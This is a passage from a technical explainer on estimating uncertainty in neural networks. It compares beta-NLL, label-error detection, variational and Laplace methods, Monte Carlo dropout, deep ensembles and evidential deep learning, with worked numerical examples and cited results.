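Setting β to 0.5 reduced the typical error on the sliding object from 0.0192 to 0.0064. For depth estimation, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the NLL worsened from 4.52 to 7.50. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 but say that the right value depends on the task. A developer may want a low β if they think the high-variance examples are outliers, or a high β if they think the examples are difficult but important. According to Lafage and colleagues, their library includes the β version but not the plain one, while a rival library, Lightning-UQ-Box, has only the plain one.

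Other fixes also have drawbacks. "Faithful" training, a baseline in *CAAL* (2026), trains the mean on its own loss and prevents the variance loss from changing the shared layers. Another option is for the network to output the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that this can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

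In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) doubt that slow learning of the mean is the main problem. They compared the plain NLL with these three repairs on molecules, photographs of faces and two tabular datasets. In most cases, all the methods predicted the mean about equally well when training continued until those predictions stopped improving. Earlier studies may have stopped training when the NLL was lowest, while predictions of the mean were still improving.

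A more serious problem in these experiments was that the predicted variances shrank almost to zero. A large network can fit its training examples nearly perfectly, including their noise, which leaves it almost no error from which to learn the variance. The variances often still ranked the inputs correctly, so multiplying them all by one constant, chosen on held-out data, was enough to restore their scale.

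Jordahn and colleagues propose training an ordinary network first, freezing it, and then fitting small linear variance predictors on held-out data. Nix and Weigend used a similar step in 1994, before a final round of joint training. The newer predictors use the intermediate layers as well as the last one, because the last layer may have lost information needed to predict the variance. For example, if the mean depends only on x₁ and the noise only on x₂, a network trained to predict the mean can discard x₂ without predicting the mean any less accurately.

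This method matched or beat joint training on NLL for most datasets, though β-NLL did better on California house prices (0.43 against 0.52). On one molecular task, it beat the jointly trained networks with just 200 held-out examples. It also leaves the original predictions unchanged, which retraining with Capsa's wrapper does not guarantee.

### Finding wrong labels

Lolla and colleagues present aleatoric uncertainty as a way to clean datasets. Their first test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with separate classes for "T-shirt/top" and "shirt". The pictures with the highest uncertainty were light sleeveless tops with similar necklines, which people also find hard to sort. This suggests the estimate responds to ambiguity, but it doesn't show that any of the labels were wrong.

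The second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lolla and colleagues relabelled 20% of the 7s as 8s, and these digits dominated the examples with the highest uncertainty, which also included a digit mislabelled in the original dataset. When the researchers corrupted more labels, the average uncertainty of each class rose. But they don't report what share of the wrong labels they found or how many false alarms there were.

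It is also unclear why the method worked so well here. Capsa's g computes the risk from the picture without using the label. If the relabelled 7s were chosen at random, nothing in the pictures sets them apart, so an ideal estimate would be equally high for all 7s, four-fifths of which are labelled correctly. The network had probably memorised some individual training pictures, which would help to find errors in the training set but not in new data.

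Specialised detectors avoid this problem by comparing the label with the prediction. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested many of them in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. For each detector, they checked as many examples as there were wrong labels and counted the wrong labels that remained. The most consistent method averages each class's predicted probability over training, then subtracts the labelled class's average from the highest average among the other classes.

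| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels wrong | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, each class to one other | 20% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, spread over all classes | 50% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10N | People, combined answers | 9% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10N | People, worst answers | 40% | 13% |
| Clothing1M | Real | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N | Real | 19% | 35% |

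The first row most resembles the MNIST test. CIFAR-10N has the same pictures as CIFAR-10, with labels from human annotators. If 4,500 of 50,000 labels were wrong, as in the third row, someone who checked the 4,500 most suspicious pictures would still miss about 1,050 errors. Part of the difference between the rows comes from the error rate, because the checker looks at fewer pictures when fewer labels are wrong. But the method missed about twice as many human errors as artificial ones even when 40% to 50% of the labels were wrong. The benchmark covers only detectors that work with ordinary training, so it has no score for Capsa's wrapper.

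Randomly changed labels are easier to detect than real labelling mistakes, partly because real mistakes cluster on particular kinds of input. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) argues that labels from crude automatic rules are more realistic than random flips, since the rules tend to fail in the same clustered way. Mistakes are also easier to detect when the two classes look different, so a 7 labelled as an 8 stands out more than a shirt labelled as a T-shirt.

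A method can rank likely label errors well and still miss many of them if its threshold is unsuitable. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a popular method called confident learning often ranked examples about as well as the newer method being tested. But confident learning's rule for deciding which examples to flag caught only 42% of the wrong labels in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays.

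In object detection datasets, where annotators draw a box around each object, the most common mistake is to miss an object. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people annotate four well-known datasets again. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 missing boxes but only 254 wrong classes. They then compared three specialised error detectors with a simple baseline, which takes the objects that a model detected but the original annotators had not marked, and ranks them by the model's confidence. The baseline performed best on all four datasets. On COCO it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of the objects it flagged were real errors.

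Penquitt and colleagues also collected at least 11 opinions on the class of each object to compare models' uncertainty with human disagreement. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Two sets of human answers about the same objects were about 0.1 apart. On COCO, the closest of six models was 0.26 from the human answers, even counting only the objects it had located correctly.

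## Epistemic uncertainty from many models

A network with a variance output still has only one setting of its weights. Other settings might fit the training data equally well and give different predictions on a new input, but the predicted variance does not reflect them. Bayesian statistics deals with this by averaging over every possible setting.

### The Bayesian average

Let w be one setting of all the weights and D the training data. The developer starts with a *prior*, p(w), which gives the plausibility of each setting before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

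p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The prediction for a new input x is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Each setting of the network's weights has its own predictive distribution, and the integral averages these distributions, counting those from settings with higher posterior probability more heavily. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares this to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

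Suppose there are only two possible settings, with equal prior probability. On each of ten training examples, the first gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.7. The posterior odds are (0.8/0.7)¹⁰, or 3.8 to 1, so the first setting has a posterior probability of 0.79. If the two settings give a new picture a 0.9 and a 0.4 chance of showing a cat, the average is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.4 ≈ 0.80. After 100 such examples, the odds are about 630,000 to 1, and the second setting barely affects the average. The posterior narrows as data accumulate, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks, as it should.

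A real network has far too many settings for this calculation. The small network in the MIT exercise has 2,209 weights. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10⁶⁶⁵ settings to check. The integral has no exact formula either, because the output depends on the weights through several nonlinear layers. For small networks, a computer can draw settings from the posterior by a long random walk that visits plausible settings more often. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, use such a network as a benchmark but note that exact Bayesian inference is often impractical for deep networks.

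Practical methods therefore average the predictions of a few settings. They choose the settings differently, so they also differ in how much computation they need and in what the spread of the predictions means.

### Variational networks

Blundell and colleagues replace each weight with a normal distribution and train its mean μ and standard deviation σ. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for every weight and sets w = μ + σε. For example, a weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.38 if ε is −1.2. The algorithm then runs the network with these weights, computes the loss, and adjusts μ and σ to reduce it. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages the network's outputs.

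The loss has two parts:

F = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[ln p(D | w)]

Here q is the learned distribution over the weights. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The second is the NLL on the training data, averaged over random draws from q. The NLL is summed over all the examples, so the second term grows with the dataset while the first does not. With more data, training therefore tends to shrink σ further for the weights that affect the NLL.

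Giving every weight its own independent distribution ignores correlations between weights. For example, the data may determine the sum of two weights precisely but each weight only loosely, which gives the two a strong negative correlation in the posterior. If the posterior is normal and the correlation is −0.9, the best independent fit under this loss gives each weight only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its true variance. The network can then look more certain than it should.

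The developer also has to choose a prior. Blundell and colleagues mix a wide and a narrow normal distribution, both centred on zero. A version described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) has default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they learned the prior from the data, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then kept the network near them.

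### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that has already been trained. Its weights, ŵ, are at or near a peak of the posterior, and the method fits a normal distribution to that peak:

p(w | D) ≈ Normal(ŵ, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ, which measures its curvature there. With a single weight and a curvature of 100, the standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. If the loss is flatter, with a curvature of only 4, many nearby values fit almost as well and the standard deviation is 0.5. More data make the peak sharper, so doubling the dataset with similar examples would roughly double the curvature and roughly halve the variance.

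The Laplace approximation leaves the original training unchanged and adds only one step, estimating the curvature from the training data. Lafage and colleagues therefore put it among the methods suited to networks that are impractical to retrain. The main obstacle is memory. A network with n weights has a curvature matrix with n² entries, which is 4.9 million for the MIT network and 625 trillion for a network with 25 million weights. Developers usually keep only the diagonal, the blocks for separate layers, or the part for the last layer. Even the full matrix describes only the region around one peak and misses any very different weight settings that fit equally well.

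### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to limit overfitting by keeping a network from depending too much on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off for predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each random pattern of switched-off units amounts to a different setting of the weights.

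Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximates variational inference in a deep *Gaussian process*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one stacks several of them. The variance of a prediction is the variance across dropout runs plus a noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani use the same noise variance for every input, but Capsa can replace it with a predicted one.

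If the network already contains dropout, Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training or extra storage. Gal and Ghahramani say the forward passes can run in parallel, so a prediction takes no longer than a single pass. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that devices with limited hardware may have to run them one after another.

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii. At a point far outside the training data, every model they tried predicted an absurd value. The network with dropout left on also had a high variance there, a sign of uncertainty that the same network lacked with dropout turned off.

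### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. Training each network on a random resample of the data, an older way to make models differ, gave worse results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

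In regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance and is trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Optionally, each network also trains on a copy of each input, shifted by 1% of the input's range in the direction that raises the loss. This makes the predictions smoother around the training examples.

Suppose five networks predict how long a parcel will take to arrive.

| Network | Mean (hours) | Variance |
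|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 |

The prediction is the average of the means, 105/5 = 21 hours. The means differ from it by −2, −1, −1, 0 and 4, so the epistemic part is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 16)/5 = 4.4. The aleatoric part is the average variance, 9/5 = 1.8. The total variance is 6.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 hours.

The fifth network accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the epistemic part would be only 0.5. Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their outputs followed a normal distribution, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 70% of the true value. Fifty dropout runs would reduce that to about 20%.

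Averaging only a few networks improves the prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate on ImageNet from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. Their ensembles of five networks had a lower NLL than dropout on eight of ten regression datasets. Part of this gain may come from the ensembles' predicted variances, since the dropout networks used one noise level for all inputs. The ensembles' typical error was sometimes larger than dropout's. On the Energy dataset, for example, the ensemble had an NLL of 1.38 against 1.99 for dropout, but a typical error of 2.09 against 1.66. Lolla and colleagues also got a lower NLL from ensembles than from dropout on all eight of their datasets.

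The four methods have quite different costs.

| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | New training with a different loss | Two numbers per weight | One run per draw |
| Laplace | Curvature estimate after ordinary training | Original weights plus the curvature | One run per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary training with dropout | Original weights | One run per pattern |
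| Deep ensemble of M networks | M ordinary trainings | M sets of weights | M runs |

### What dropout's spread measures

Dropout is the cheapest of these methods to add to a network that already uses it, but several researchers doubt that its spread measures ignorance. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread exactly for a very simple network, which adds up K weights and switches each off with probability p. After training on targets with an average of ȳ, its outputs have a variance of

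K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K − Kp + p)²

With 500 weights and an average target of 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.20 at a rate of 50%. The formula omits the number of training examples and the noise in the targets, but it includes the average target, so the network looks less certain whenever it predicts a larger number. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same dependence on the dropout rate and the size of the output in deeper, nonlinear networks. This may partly explain the carbon dioxide result, since a network that extrapolates to an extreme value would have a wide spread from the size of its output alone.

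Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for any network with a fixed dropout rate. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights are optimal and the spread does not change. A Bayesian would count the second copies as further evidence and become more certain. Osband and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat contrived", but Verdoja and Kyrki's formula has the same property when the extra examples are new.

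Defenders of dropout reply that the rate need not be fixed. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) argues that a smaller rate can lower a model's epistemic uncertainty, and that the developer can find this rate by testing several on held-out data. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation, though it doesn't guarantee how fast the spread will shrink. Tuning also does little to change where the spread is high. A lower rate reduces the spread everywhere, but a good estimate should be low near the training data and high elsewhere.

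Djupskås and colleagues tested this on a wavy curve. They trained networks on 15, 50 or 150 points, leaving a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with sampled weights both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's spread stayed about the same everywhere. On a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors in the region without data, but its spread was no larger there. These are small problems with one main dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method.

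Combining dropout networks trained from different starting weights did widen the spread in the gap. This fits the suggestion in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) that dropout makes only small changes around a single fitted network. Networks trained separately can fill a gap in different ways.

Researchers also disagree about the theory behind MC dropout. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original one. On test problems with a known exact answer, its posterior assigned zero probability to the true model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer to interpret dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, at least when the dropout rate is not tuned on the data.

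### A large test under changing data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the methods on data that differed from the training set. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths, none of which changed the correct labels. Each ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout and variational networks averaged their predictions over 128 runs. The comparison also included *temperature scaling*, which divides a trained network's class scores by one constant chosen on held-out data.

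The table gives the median result over the 80 distorted test sets. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier score | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier score | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational network | 0.363 | 0.064 | Not tested | Not tested |
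| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Ensembles had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Dropout was about as well calibrated as ensembles on CIFAR-10, but it had a worse Brier score than a single network on ImageNet. The methods differed more on the harder test sets. On a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the ECE was above 0.110 for ensembles, 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for a single network. All methods got worse as distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images was a poor predictor of calibration on distorted ones.

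The variational network did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger problems. For CIFAR-10, they made only some layers random and had to tune the starting values carefully. In predicting clicks on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the variational network's median NLL was 7.48, compared with 0.79 for a single network.

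Ensembles also did less well on the advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by replacing some of the categories with random ones. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but their median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097. Dropout had the best ECE, 0.085, and overtook ensembles on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random.

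In a test on bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Ensembles again did best. But even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

These results are seven years old and come mostly from networks that are small by current standards. They are still good evidence that separately trained networks can help when the data change, and that a method's success on handwritten digits may not carry over to harder tasks.

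### Ensembles and the missing prior

The deep ensemble method does not explicitly use a prior or a posterior. Osband and colleagues think this matters most for a system that has to explore. Suppose a program is searching for rewards in a game and has found none. Every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the program has never visited. Because the networks then agree, the program has no reason to search further.

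To remedy this, Osband and colleagues add a second network with fixed random weights to each ensemble member. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Suppose the fixed networks of two members output 3 and −2 at a training point where the target is 0. The trainable networks learn to output −3 and 2 there, so both sums are 0. Away from the data, the trainable networks have not learned to cancel the fixed ones, so the two sums usually differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the targets.

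Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argue that ordinary ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. Each trained network is a setting of the weights with high posterior probability, so averaging several networks gives a crude estimate of the Bayesian integral over the weights. In their view, an ensemble may come closer to the Bayesian average than a variational network or a Laplace approximation, because its members can reach separate peaks of the posterior.

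Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe their method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting is true and gradually selects it. In the example with two settings, the odds reached 630,000 to 1 after 100 examples, while an ensemble would still weight the two equally. If neither setting is quite right, a fixed mixture of the two may predict better than the one Bayesian averaging selects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that even an exact Bayesian average may be unreliable when the data change.

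Both sides can accept the experimental results, since an ensemble may predict well for either reason, but they interpret the disagreement between networks differently. If the networks are fair samples from a posterior, their spread represents uncertainty given the prior. Otherwise, the spread is still a useful signal, but the developer has to check its scale against data.

### Larger networks

An ensemble of five has five times as many weights as one of its members, so perhaps a single larger network would do as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) is the best-known statement of this objection. Ovadia and colleagues had tested the effect of size earlier by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong distortion, which is evidence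 against the idea that any extra capacity would help. But doubling the filters only multiplies the number of weights by about four, and the ensembles had ten networks, so the test didn't compare an ensemble with a single network of the same total size.

The members of an ensemble may also disagree less as they get larger, an effect Andreas Kirsch calls "epistemic uncertainty collapse". A large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones inside it. If it averages K independent parts, the variance between large networks is 1/K of the variance between the parts. With ten parts, the epistemic variance of 4.4 in the parcel example would fall to 0.44.

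Some of that fall could reflect better accuracy, because an average of ten predictions is often more accurate than one. But the same calculation applies to an input unlike anything in the training data, where all the parts may be wrong in the same direction. A developer who moves to a larger model should therefore not reuse the old disagreement threshold.

### Cheaper ensembles and pretrained models

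Several methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble without storing and running every network in full. *BatchEnsemble* keeps one shared matrix of weights per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 numbers to the shared million. *Masksembles* switches units off, as dropout does, but in a few fixed patterns instead of random ones. *MIMO* (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to make predictions for several inputs at once, so giving it copies of the same input produces several predictions for that input. *Packed-Ensembles* puts several narrower networks side by side within a single network.

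When Lafage and colleagues trained four-member versions to label street scenes, a full deep ensemble was more accurate than all the more efficient methods. Of those methods, only Packed-Ensembles beat a single network on the main accuracy measure. Packed-Ensembles used a quarter of the deep ensemble's parameters, and they suspect that its member networks were too narrow.

Whether a full ensemble is worth the extra computation also depends on the task. In Hofman and colleagues' 2026 tests on ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but a deep ensemble was clearly better at detecting very unfamiliar images.

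These methods are much harder to use with large pretrained models because of the memory they need. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A variational version would need 28 gigabytes, an ensemble of five would need 70, and the full curvature matrix for a Laplace approximation would have 49 billion billion entries.

Pretraining also removes a source of disagreement between ensemble members. Deep ensembles depend on random starting weights, but a developer who adapts five copies of one pretrained model starts them all with nearly the same weights. The copies may then share whatever mistakes the model learned in pretraining. Lafage and colleagues avoided this with an image model by repeating the whole process three times, including pretraining. The ensemble classified 82.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.7% for a single model. Few developers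 could afford to repeat pretraining for a large language model.

A developer can reduce the computation by freezing the pretrained weights and treating only a small added part as uncertain. A *low-rank adapter*, for example, changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices with a width of 8 contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. Because the adapter is so small, the developer can train several as an ensemble or fit a Laplace approximation to one.

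The spread then reflects only uncertainty about the adapter, because the frozen weights are the same in every member. Ovadia and colleagues' experiments give some reason for caution about modelling uncertainty in only part of a network. They applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone, which takes little more computation than running a single network. On distorted images this gave little or no improvement over the single network, and last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs than dropout throughout the network.

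## Evidential networks and the attempt to separate the two uncertainties

Ensembles and dropout need several runs to estimate how much a prediction might vary, but an *evidential network* needs only one. It outputs the parameters of a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible predictive distributions. The designers of these networks interpret a narrow distribution as a sign that the network has learned the probabilities well, and a wide one as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, two founders of Themis AI, helped develop the version for regression, but it is not among the five wrappers that Lolla and colleagues describe.

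### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced a classifier's softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative number eₖ for each class, which they call the evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1:

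αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ

The expected probability of class k is p̂ₖ = αₖ/S. With K classes, the overall uncertainty is u = K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues treat u as epistemic uncertainty. In their example with ten classes, one class has 40 units of evidence and the others have none, so S = 50 and u = 0.2. The favoured class has an expected probability of 41/50 = 0.82.

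The entropy formula for ensembles also works here, with an average over the Dirichlet distribution in place of the average over members. In bits,

aleatoric = (1/ln 2) Σₖ p̂ₖ [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

epistemic = H(p̂) − aleatoric

Here ψ is the digamma function. When the parameters are whole numbers, the bracket is the sum of 1/n for n from αₖ + 1 to S. With parameters 2, 1 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, the bracket is 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 for the cat and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08 for both the dog and the horse. The weighted average is 0.83 nats, or 1.20 bits.

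| Evidence for cat, dog, horse | Dirichlet parameters | u | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 19, 9, 9 | 20, 10, 10 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.04 |

The last two rows give the same predictive distribution, 50% cat and 25% each for dog and horse, so a softmax output could not distinguish them. They differ in how uncertain those probabilities are. The cat's probability has a standard deviation of 0.22 with little evidence and 0.08 with a lot.

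Sensoy and colleagues train the network on the expected squared error, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

L = Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)]

If the picture shows a cat, the first term adds up to 0.375 in both of the last two rows. The second term falls from 0.125 with little evidence to 0.015 with much. The network can therefore lower this loss by scaling up all its evidence, without improving its probabilities.

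To prevent this, Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty. They remove the evidence for the correct class and measure how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from one with no evidence. For the cat picture, the penalty is 0 in the second row and 2.20 in the third, where the network also assigns evidence to dog and horse. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. They want the total evidence to shrink to zero for any picture that the network cannot classify correctly.

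"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" tests networks on a handwritten 1 as it is gradually rotated. An ordinary network called it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. The paper also trains networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tests them on the other five. The evidential network spread its probabilities over the unfamiliar pictures more evenly than dropout, an ensemble or variational networks did. Its accuracy on the familiar classes was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout and 79% for the ensemble.

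### Evidence in regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to numerical predictions. They assume that the true value y comes from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define a *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution over the mean and variance:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

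μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

The prediction is γ. The outputs ν and α work like counts of imaginary observations, with ν observations behind the estimate of the mean and 2α behind the estimate of the variance. The two uncertainties are

aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1))

Suppose a network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, with ν = 3, α = 3 and β = 6. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1) = 6/2 = 3 square metres. Dividing this by ν gives an epistemic variance of 3/3 = 1 square metre. If ν were 30, the epistemic variance would be 0.1 square metres.

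Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a *Student's t* distribution for y, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The loss is the NLL of this distribution plus a penalty:

L = −ln St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α) + λ|y − γ|(2ν + α)

The three values after the semicolon are the curve's centre, its squared width and its degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are. The more evidence the network assigns to a wrong prediction, the more the penalty adds to the loss. The penalty's weight, λ, needs tuning because the network becomes overconfident if λ is zero and too uncertain if λ is large.

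The main experiment used more than 27,000 indoor photographs, and the models predicted depth at every pixel. Amini and colleagues compared the evidential network with ensembles and dropout, training each model three times. The table shows the versions with five networks or five dropout runs.

| | Evidential | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 7.8 | 39.2 | 7.8 |
| Time per prediction (milliseconds) | 3 | 10 | 31 |
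| Typical error | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| NLL | −1.13 | −1.08 | −1.23 |

The savings in time and memory are clear, but the differences in error and NLL are small compared with the spread of the results. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential method, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, the evidential network's uncertainty rose about as distinctly as it did with ensembles and dropout.

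Amini and colleagues admitted in their reply to reviewers that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They relied on the test results instead.

### What labels can teach

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) first argues that labels do not record an observer's uncertainty about the probability of an outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The share of heads in a long record approaches 70%, so a network can learn that probability by minimizing a suitable loss. To learn a second-order distribution, which represents uncertainty about that probability, the network would similarly need a sample of different probabilities for the same coin. The record cannot provide one because the coin has only one probability of landing heads.

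Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the learner, since one that considers a wider range of models will be less certain after seeing the same data. Bengs and colleagues therefore ask for only two minimal properties. The average uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the second-order distribution should shrink to a single point at the truth.

Some losses, including Sensoy and colleagues', average over the second-order distribution. For the squared error and the NLL, the average loss over a spread of probabilities is never lower than the loss of their average. A learner that has seen seven heads in ten flips therefore minimizes its loss by putting all its second-order probability on 0.7, just as it would after seven million heads in ten million flips. In the cat example, extra evidence likewise reduced the second term from 0.125 to 0.015.

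A penalty for moving away from a prior can stop this, but the way these methods apply it creates another problem. A Bayesian counts the prior once and weighs it against all the data, so it matters less and less. An evidential loss usually adds the penalty to every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where this leads. For a common group of losses with penalty weight λ, the best Dirichlet parameters for an input x are

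α(x) = α₀ + p(x)/λ

Here α₀ is the vector of the prior's parameters, usually all equal to 1, and p(x) is the vector of true class probabilities. The formula does not include the number of training examples. The following table applies it to a fair coin, with λ = 0.1, and compares the results with those of a Bayesian who starts from the same prior.

| Flips | Bayesian parameters | Bayesian epistemic (bits) | Evidential parameters | Evidential epistemic (bits) |
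|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 6 | 0.058 | 6, 6 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 51, 51 | 0.007 | 6, 6 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 501, 501 | 0.0007 | 6, 6 | 0.058 |

The two agree at ten flips only because 1/λ happens to be 10. A developer could reduce λ as the dataset grows, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the developer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand. A real network's training set may also hold thousands of pictures of cats and only a handful of horses, and a single λ cannot reflect both numbers.

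Shen and colleagues saw the predicted behaviour in trained networks. As they added training data, test accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although noise in the data cannot depend on a training setting.

Their formula does not exactly match Sensoy and colleagues' method, because it does not remove the correct class's evidence before applying the penalty. The same problem remains in the full method, since the average loss still depends on how often each label occurs and not on how many labels there are. With the penalty at full weight, the loss for a fair coin is lowest when both parameters are about 1.12, which makes u about 0.89 even after a million flips. But after a single flip that lands heads, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for heads grows, so u tends to 0. In this example u measures how much the labels conflict,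 which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty.

### Four outputs for a three-parameter curve

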